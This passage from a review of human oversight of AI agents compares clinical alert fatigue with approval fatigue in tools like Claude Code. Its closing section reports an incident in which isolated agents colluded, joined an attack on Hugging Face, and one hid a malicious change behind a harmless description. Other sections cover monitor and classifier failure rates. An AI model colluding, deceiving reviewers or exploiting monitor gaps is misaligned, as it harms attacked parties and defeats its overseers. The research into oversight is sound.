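Participants' confidence did not indicate which defects they had missed. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task, and gave a 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects with a valid rating (79%). Average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed in the second round, after participants had seen the first-round results. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A company might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked as carefully as usual than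 by asking how sure they are.

Participants also spent longer on the defects they fixed, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the others, although some of that time went into the repair. They spent a larger share of the time not typing, which may mean they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good reviews from poor ones.

### After a visible failure

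Across the programming experiment, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it, so seeing a failure didn't seem to make them more careful with what followed. In the interviews, though, one person recalled that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it."

The timing of the silent defect may have hidden an effect. Participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

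But the second figure comes from six people, and fixing one more defect would have doubled it. The two groups also had partly different tasks. The difference remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive because the groups were small. It is too early to schedule reviews around this result. Still, it raises a doubt about commitments made only once, at the start of a long job, since an agent's later successes might make the reviewer forget why she had wanted to check.

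### The missing experiment

None of these studies of agents asked people to commit to anything before they saw the agent's work. Participants in the study by He and colleagues edited a plan the agent had already drafted, and those in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues wrote tests after the agent had written the code. The evidence is most promising for reviewer-designed tests, but nothing yet shows that they work better when reviewers write them before seeing the agent's work.

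An experiment could separate the effect of writing tests from the effect of writing them before seeing the agent's code. One group of programmers would write tests with known answers while the agent worked, a second would write them after reading its code, and a third would review the code as usual. If the first group caught more silent defects than the second, anchoring on the agent's code would be a likely reason. If the first two groups did equally well and better than the third, the tests would help regardless of when they were written. Half of the code should be correct, to check whether any group caught more defects only by rejecting more code overall.

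The study would need to be much larger than the existing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of defects caught from 39% to 59%, each group would have to review about 100 silent defects, and more if each person reviewed several.

Writing tests beforehand might add less time with an agent than an early judgment adds in a clinic. A physician who judges first delays looking at an answer that is already available, whereas an agent's user has to wait for the work anyway. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed spent that time scrolling through YouTube. The experiment should therefore record both how long the reviewer's own work takes and how long the whole task takes. A fourth group could write down only a prediction of the result. This would take a few seconds and test whether even a small commitment makes people look more closely.

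## How often an interface should interrupt its user

Someone who starts a long agent task intending to check it carefully may lose that intention by the end. In the programming experiment, any extra care after a visible failure seemed to fade after a correct result. An interruption at the right moment could bring the reviewer's attention back, as hospital alerts are meant to do. But frequent interruptions lead to alert fatigue in clinicians and approval fatigue in people who use agents.

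### Alerts and approval requests

A drug alert appears because software has found a possible problem, such as two medicines that interact. The physician can override the alert and prescribe the drugs anyway. An approval request usually appears because of the type of action the agent is about to take, whether or not anything seems wrong with it. The owner of the shop with the billing error might get the same kind of request before the agent tests a copy of the program and before it sends refunds.

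A physician can leave a passive alert unread and keep working, but an agent waiting for approval can't continue until its user responds. A user who wants the agent to repair her program therefore has a reason to click "allow" that is unrelated to the command.

A high override rate for hospital alerts is comparable to a high approval rate for an agent's requests. Although overriding an alert rejects the software's advice and approving a request accepts the agent's proposal, both let the interrupted action go ahead.

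### How often clinicians override alerts

The monitors on 66 intensive care beds at one hospital produced more than two million alerts in a month, according to PSNet's patient safety guide *Alert Fatigue* (2019, last reviewed in 2024). Estimates of the share of alerts that clinicians override range from 49% to 96%, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

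To find out why, Ancker's team analysed records from 2010 to mid-2013 for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

The researchers compared two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort into useful and useless. The other was desensitization, in which people respond less and less to the same alert as they get used to it.

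The results supported overload as the explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

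Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in ways the records didn't show. Their finding on repeats is still useful to designers. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Users are likely to answer just as automatically if an agent asks for permission every time it reruns the same harmless test.

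### Poor alerts or poor attention

Even careful clinicians can have a high override rate. According to PSNet, the vast majority of alerts have no clinical consequence, and clinicians should ignore them. If 95 of 100 alerts are trivial, a physician who correctly overrides only those 95 has the same 95% override rate as one who overrides 95 at random and misses nearly all of the five that matter.

A physician who ignores alerts can do serious harm. PSNet describes a hospitalized teenager who received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the physician who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts."

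Researchers rarely measure this difference. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten of them reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one stated how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a substitute.

Comparing types of alert is one way to tell the two apart. Ray and colleagues reason that clinicians who are tired of alerts in general should override every type at a similar rate. In a study they discuss, however, override rates varied by type, and clinicians made the most wrong overrides on drug-interaction alerts, although these did not have the highest override rate. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may not have made it clear. In that case, stating the danger more clearly would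 help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could remove some that matter.

Ray's team propose to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall from baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, after allowing for other causes. They have not yet tested the measure. It would also suit approval requests, but a company would need someone to re-examine a sample of the approved actions to find out which were safe.

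### How rare problems produce false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose software checks completed agent runs and flags suspicious ones for a safety reviewer. It catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Both rates are invented, but they would make it a fairly good detector. If b is the share of runs that are bad, the chance that a flagged run really is bad is:

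P(bad | flagged) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to two imaginary agents, one that misbehaves in 0.8% of its runs and one that misbehaves in 8%. These rates are invented too.

| Out of 10,000 runs | 0.8% bad | 8% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 800 |
| Bad runs flagged | 72 | 720 |
| Good runs flagged | 496 | 460 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 61% |

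The detector is the same in both columns, but with the better-behaved agent, a reviewer would open about eight flagged runs to find a bad one. If a company switched to that agent, its reviewers would dismiss a far larger share of flags, even if they were as careful as before. A manager who looked only at the dismissal rate might think they had stopped paying attention.

For half its flags to be right with the better-behaved agent, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.7% of good runs instead of 5%. A developer can usually get closer to that rate by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more bad runs.

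### What hospitals do about too many alerts

Better targeting removes false alarms without hiding real problems. For example, a hospital can show warnings about kidney-damaging drugs only for patients whose test results indicate high risk. PSNet also recommends sorting alerts into tiers by severity and letting only the most severe ones interrupt. The rest can appear as an icon or a note that a clinician may open or ignore.

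Hospitals can also remove weak alerts. In one case that Ancker and colleagues cite, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell only from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant ones. According to PSNet, developers have been reluctant to remove alerts for fear of lawsuits if a patient is harmed without one.

Timing matters as well as relevance, because clinicians may dismiss even an important alert if it appears while they are trying to do something else. In the hospital interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared as they opened the chart, when "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority".

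Some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason for overriding a severe alert, and some researchers have tried software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and stops showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that these methods and tiered alerts have all proved feasible in single-site studies. Software that learns from overrides may, however, learn to hide important warnings that a tired physician has been ignoring.

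When alerts are too frequent, staff sometimes switch them off or avoid using them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counts 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, and some of these reported this behaviour.

### Tiered alerts in Nairobi's clinics

A system called AI Consult combines several of these remedies. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat most of the patients. In the version that Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It returns one of three colours:

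- *Green*: a tick shows that the model found no problem.
- *Yellow*: a bell indicates a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- *Red*: a pop-up describes a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

The clinician makes the final decision in every case. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

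Penda adjusted the thresholds by putting examples of each colour into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, always produced a red alert, and at first many gaps in the patient's history did too. The alerts about history were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy them all, so Penda relaxed the standard.

Penda also needed several attempts to get the timing right. It considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert and repeat the cycle.

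Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The difference grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the advice. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and both companies had an interest in a favorable result.

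OpenAI describes AI Consult as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error, but it still interrupted clinicians often. The share of visits with an initial red result fell from 45% early in the study to 35% by the end. Korom's team think clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that caused red alerts. Some of the fall may also reflect fuller notes, since a missing entry was enough to trigger a red alert.

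### A randomized trial of the same system

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI Consult benefited patients, and any benefit was probably modest.

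The records did improve with AI Consult. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes appropriate when the clinician had it. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the interruptions did not slow clinicians down much.

A panel in the trial also examined 1,000 red alerts, a check that most studies of alerts leave out, and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of the clinicians' responses were not justified, and bad alerts can't account for most of those.

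Alert fatigue is one possible explanation, but Agweyu and colleagues did not report whether responses got worse over time, which is the change Ray's team would look for. Clinicians may also have had reasons they didn't write down. Neither study compared the three colours with a simpler design, so the improvement in the records could have come entirely from the advice rather than the tiers.

### Approval requests in Claude Code

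In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which software, instead of the user, decides on most of the agent's approval requests. In August, the setting became the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company made the change partly because users were approving 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. As with overrides, those approvals could be correct if the requests were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to say no. Plans come up less often than commands and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. Many people also seem to have found the requests a nuisance, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched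 off, much as some hospital staff switched off alarms.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

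This is the closest thing to a measurement of approval fatigue in agent users. Like the measure that Ray's team propose, it tracks correct responses instead of all responses, but it covers a single session instead of months. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The early figure is more worrying than the later one, because even people who had seen few requests approved about five in six dangerous commands.

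### Interruptions by users and by the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users shift from approving steps to interrupting as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

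The company takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each step. That may be partly true, but only some interruptions are about safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching, and while most turns last less than a minute, the longest ran for over 45 minutes.

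Claude Code sometimes stops on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval of an action 11% of the time. A choice may hold people's attention better than a request for permission, because they can't just click "allow" out of habit. Anthropic has not tested whether users think harder about these questions, and acknowledges that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments.

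### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, sets out a mathematical reason for asking less often. Software scores each action an agent proposes for risk, then allows the low-scoring ones and escalates the others to a person. The person reviews perfectly up to some capacity C, and then gets worse with every further request. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

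r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The safest policy is to escalate a moderate number of actions, because the software itself lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too few, and the tired reviewer lets them through if it escalates too many.

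Turan ran the model on 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

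The reviewer in this study is simulated. Turan assumed how quickly attention fades and did not fit the curve to real people, so the model shows only that asking more often *can* make an agent less safe. The percentages are also no guide to practice, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous enough to need approval or a ban. Such actions are far rarer in ordinary work, so the best share to escalate would probably be much lower.

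Some actions don't have a clearly correct label. Three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules) judged the same actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In Turan's model, a reviewer at the start of a session catches every dangerous action. That seems too optimistic, because Claude Code's testers caught only about 17%. If real users perform similarly, an interface will need to make the danger in each request easier to see, as well as send fewer requests.

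### Choosing which cases a clinician reviews

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to direct clinicians to the cases where the AI's diagnosis is most likely to be wrong. The study used a small AI model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The model questions a patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then scores whether the evidence it collected is sufficient for a diagnosis, with its earlier reasoning and diagnosis hidden so that a persuasive argument for the diagnosis can't raise the score.

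On 551 cases of common acute illness, the system would have accepted the half with the highest scores and sent the rest to clinicians. Of the accepted diagnoses, 98.9% were correct. The other half contained 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses, so about 31% of the cases sent to clinicians would have been wrong, compared with 16% of all cases. Clinicians would have half as many cases to review and would find errors about twice as often, which should help them stay alert.

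The system also has a rule for when to stop accepting cases on its own. A hospital first tests the system on local cases and calculates a confidence range for the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct. If the lower end of that range falls below 95%, the hospital can have the model repeat each consultation five times and accept only diagnoses on which the runs agree. If that fails too, clinicians review everything. Five runs were necessary for acute abdominal pain, where several illnesses look alike. For a mixture of specialties, and for liver cancer records without imaging, clinicians had to review every case.

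Qiu and colleagues tested the score on 1,605 benchmark cases and hospital records, with simulated consultations for most of them. No clinician reviewed a case in the study, and no patient received care based on it. The figures measure how well the score sorts cases, but the benefit depends on clinicians catching the errors sent to them. Three misdiagnoses were not sent to clinicians, so no human would have checked them.

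### The case for automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode works in tiers, somewhat like AI Consult. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without asking. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval.

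Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The classifier's performance also stayed the same however long the session lasted.

Anthropic sampled real sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the sessions. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment.

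Automation also makes false alarms less disruptive. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of a set of real dangerous ones. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A person who received those warnings might soon ignore them. An agent usually tries another route, so a mistaken block causes a short delay without interrupting anyone.

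### The case against

That earlier test is also the best argument for caution. Its 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though the true rate is uncertain because the sample was so small. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as risky but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Automatic approval leaves that judgement to the classifier, although the user is the best judge of what she meant.

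The classifier's two stages show how hard it is to reduce both kinds of mistake. The first is a quick check that missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions, as Penda did when it relaxed its red alerts.

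Auto mode does much better than human testers who click through requests, but Anthropic says it is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and still recommends that people check changes to those systems themselves. Anthropic sells auto mode and ran or commissioned most of the tests, and nobody has published a similar comparison with reviewers who had few requests, enough time and a personal stake in the outcome.

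The classifier also checks only whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, not whether the work is right. If the coding agent overlooks a group of customers who are owed refunds, its commands may all be harmless even though the result is wrong. Automatic approval therefore doesn't replace the review at the end, and reviewers still need the measures that keep them alert and in practice for the decisions they make.

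Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that developers should let agents do more only where evidence shows that the system can detect failures, recover from them safely and leave people in control. By that standard, routine approvals are a good first requirement to relax, because most of them concern actions that are easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If interfaces interrupted people only for those, a 200-action task would produce one or two approval requests on average.

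In the billing repair, the refund command would be the one red alert. Less urgent doubts, such as an assumption about which customers are exempt from tax, could appear in the final summary without interrupting the owner, like AI Consult's yellow bell. Because she would see so few red alerts, the refund alert could list every customer and amount, and she would have a better chance of noticing a name that shouldn't be there.

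## How safety reviewers differ from clinicians

The shop's owner can notice a wrong name on the refund list because she knows her customers. A safety reviewer at the company that built the agent would not recognize any of the names. She would be checking for other problems, such as refunds that nobody had approved, and the shop's run might be one of thousands in her queue. She would also have to consider that the agent's account of its own work could be false, which a clinician using a risk score rarely has to do.

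### Six points of comparison

The table compares the two jobs on points that affect screen design. The entries for safety reviewers are partly inference, because published accounts describe investigations and test programmes more often than a normal working day.

| | Clinician | Safety reviewer | Consequence for the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the task | Has made the same kind of decision without AI | May know how agents fail, but not the task in front of her | Explain the task and what a correct run would contain |
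| Unit of review | One patient | Often thousands of runs | Start with search and grouping, then open single runs |
| Time limit | Seconds to weeks, depending on the illness | None for a finished run, perhaps minutes for a live one | Keep live alarms apart from later review |
| True answer | Often emerges from a biopsy or the patient's progress | May never emerge | Supply feedback through planted cases with known answers |
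| Power to stop the action | Orders the treatment herself | Can halt a live run if she has the controls, but can only report a finished one | Show what has already taken effect and who can reverse it |
| Personal responsibility | Holds a licence and answers for the patient | Usually answers to an employer | Name the person who decides doubtful cases |

Some clinical work is closer to the opposite of what the middle column describes. A doctor treating sepsis never learns what would have happened if she had chosen a different treatment. Radiologists are probably the nearest clinical equivalent to safety reviewers. They judge one image after another, usually without examining the patient, and the 11 radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* each read about 31 chest X-rays a day.

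Like clinicians, safety reviewers depend on records that someone or something else produced, see far more normal cases than bad ones, and can accept a plausible answer too quickly. Findings about attention and automation bias are therefore more likely to carry over to agent oversight than displays designed for a trained reader and a single patient.

### Developers who check their agents' code

Field studies of people who oversee AI at work are rare. The participants in the three below were software developers, people with grading experience, and university tutors, and none were full-time safety reviewers.

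*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. They rarely watched agents work. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent mid-task was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Most of the tasks were small, so people who supervise longer runs may need to watch more closely.

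The developers did much of their oversight before a run began. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and others split a job into pieces they could test separately. A safety reviewer examines a run after someone else has made these choices. Her screen should show which limits were in force, because otherwise she can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or never received it.

The developers checked code more carefully when they would have to answer for it. One read and approved every line that joined a larger system, because colleagues would base decisions on that developer's understanding of it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The developers' knowledge also affected their checks. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". A safety reviewer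 who covers many kinds of work may spend much of the day checking work in areas they barely know.

When developers asked an agent to fix one fault, it sometimes also changed other parts of the code, so they felt they had to read everything again. A screen that marked each change since the last review would reduce this work for both developers and safety reviewers, provided that ordinary software, not the agent, produced the comparison.

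### Graders who regraded everything

Reviewers who know a task well can have the opposite problem and redo it themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marks on student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started grading every test themselves, and all four groups later agreed that this couldn't work. One participant said the layout looked like an ordinary pile of exams and had led them back to "old habits".

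When the groups sketched better screens, two removed the accept and reject buttons beside each test and kept a single button for finishing the session. One of these two also separated finding an error from correcting it. All the groups added ways to sort or filter the tests, for example so that a reviewer could begin where the AI was least confident. These ideas suit a reviewer with thousands of runs better than the usual approval request does, because a button beside every item suggests that she should judge every item.

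The graders' feelings about students also influenced which errors they looked for. One concentrated on tests with full marks, the most efficient place to find points the AI had awarded wrongly, but disliked lowering people's grades. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and found that work more satisfying. Safety reviewers who choose their own cases could likewise look for one kind of error more than another, so their company should assign at least some of the cases itself.

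Faas and colleagues collected opinions and paper sketches. They did not measure whether any of the designs helped graders find more wrong marks.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

A longer study comes closer to a safety reviewer's routine. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students, and each tutor had to comment on at least five anonymised conversations a week. The tutors skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

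The tutors had enough time and plenty of freedom, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it made any difference, even after the researchers used their comments to change the assistant. That happened only once, in week nine, when the researchers revised its instructions to ask for shorter explanations and less revealing hints. A doctor who changes a treatment usually sees the patient again, but the tutors had no such follow-up.

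The tutors also had no agreed standard. One tutor objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Several asked for common guidance, partly so that the result would be fair to students.

In week nine the tutors also received a new interface. They most valued a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones, which they had previously done through private channels. Neither feature gave them a standard for what the AI ought to do. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show such a standard and where reviewers disagree, but that the organisation has to set it. The tutors had the new features for only about three weeks, and the study measured their experience of the work, not how many bad answers they caught.

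Safety reviewers are likely to have the same difficulty, because the definition of "unsafe" is less settled than that of "pneumonia". If an agent reads a file outside its project to fix a fault more quickly, one reviewer may report it and another may let it pass. Their screen could show the written rule and earlier decisions on similar runs beside the run under review. It could also show a reviewer what happened after her last report, such as whether a developer removed the agent's access to those files.

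Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but reviewers who learn a subject from the AI they are reviewing have less independent knowledge for judging it. A safety reviewer who doesn't know the task is safer starting with an explanation from a person or a manual than with the agent's own.

### What clinicians and AI experts want to know

People who build AI systems tend to ask about the system, while clinicians ask about the case. In the chest X-ray interviews, both the radiologists and the ten AI experts wanted a heatmap and a confidence level. But the radiologists cared more about having an uncluttered screen with urgent findings first and a heatmap they could switch on after reading the film. Several radiologists already formed their own diagnosis before consulting the AI and then re-examined any disagreement, so they were following the Delayed Prediction pattern even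 though no screen required it.

The AI experts wanted to add information about the training data and the model's blind spots. One warned that a high confidence score does not mean the heatmap marks the right place, which users could easily miss. Another objected to even one extra click, because a doctor who does a task 100 times would have to make that click 100 times.

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and showed them three ways of documenting a model. The clinicians wanted to know whether their own patient resembled the people in the training data, and whom the developers had left out. They found an overall performance score hard to act on and preferred numbers tied to a decision, such as how many patients the model would wrongly clear. They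 liked a short summary, with details available for those who had time.

The groups disagreed about how to prevent misuse. Some AI experts thought the software should refuse to make predictions outside its intended scope, or at least show a pop-up. Some clinicians replied that scope was for them to judge, since a healthy 72-year-old may be fitter than a patient in her sixties. Others doubted that colleagues would read another pop-up. But clinicians can misjudge scope. Mingels cites a case in which people chose initial breast cancer treatment with the help of a tool designed for patients who had already finished treatment.

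A safety reviewer needs both kinds of information. To judge one run, she needs a short display of the relevant evidence, as the radiologists did. To judge the agent, she needs to know where it tends to fail and whether anyone has tested it on similar tasks, which is the closest equivalent to the clinicians' question about the patients in the training data. The case for fixed limits is also stronger for agents than in a clinic, because an agent may act before anyone has read its output, while a doctor can catch an out-of-scope prediction before it affects the patient.

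These are stated preferences from small groups, and the AI experts worked on medical systems. Neither study examined what would help someone detect an agent's misconduct.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI agents can do and how they behave. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, these tests produce thousands of transcripts, each as long as dozens of pages. An early case study, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 transcripts, which would fill about 153,000 pages at 24 pages each. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible and used language models to help search for cheating.

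Reviewers therefore begin with software that narrows the search. Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, originally had a language model search every run for a behaviour the reviewer described, then grouped the results. Transluce's *Search and clustering* now recommends a different main workflow, in which a coding agent first drafts a plan for the analysis. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of a reviewer who wants to know whether agents tried to open files that don't exist. A model answers this question for each transcript separately, and a later step sorts the failures by cause.

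AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, which runs automatic checks called scanners. Some scanners search for a fixed pattern of text, while others use a language model to make a judgement. They can flag refusals, faults in the test environment, and signs that an agent has recognised a test. Users can also compare a scanner's results with examples that people have labelled. AISI says its newer tool, Transect, helps reviewers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

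These tools reverse the order of clinical cohort displays. A clinician starts with one patient and looks up similar people, whereas a safety reviewer starts with the whole group of runs and has to find the one that needs attention. A reviewer who opens only the flagged runs sees only the kinds of behaviour somebody thought to describe. Labelled examples can show how well a scanner finds those behaviours, but not which others it misses.

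A random sample of the unflagged runs gives some protection. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the unflagged runs were bad, the chance of this result would be:

P(no bad runs in 300) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to about 5% when p is 1%, so she can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged runs are bad. In a set of 6,390 runs, that could still leave about 60 bad ones, so sampling can show that a problem isn't common but is a poor way to find a rare and serious one. The calculation also assumes that she would recognise a bad run while reading 7,200 pages (300 runs at 24 pages each).

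### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a detailed first-hand account of this work. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

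The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not have read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators then had to check.

The AI analysts made mistakes that took some time to discover. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and gave the change a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the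 case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A hospital that asks for a second opinion can choose a doctor who had no part in the first. A safety team can similarly use models from different developers, and some evidence suggests that the choice of developer matters. *How good are slop-vestigators* compared AI investigators' findings with those of a published investigation of another group of agents. The best models recovered at most 51% of the published findings, and OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company.

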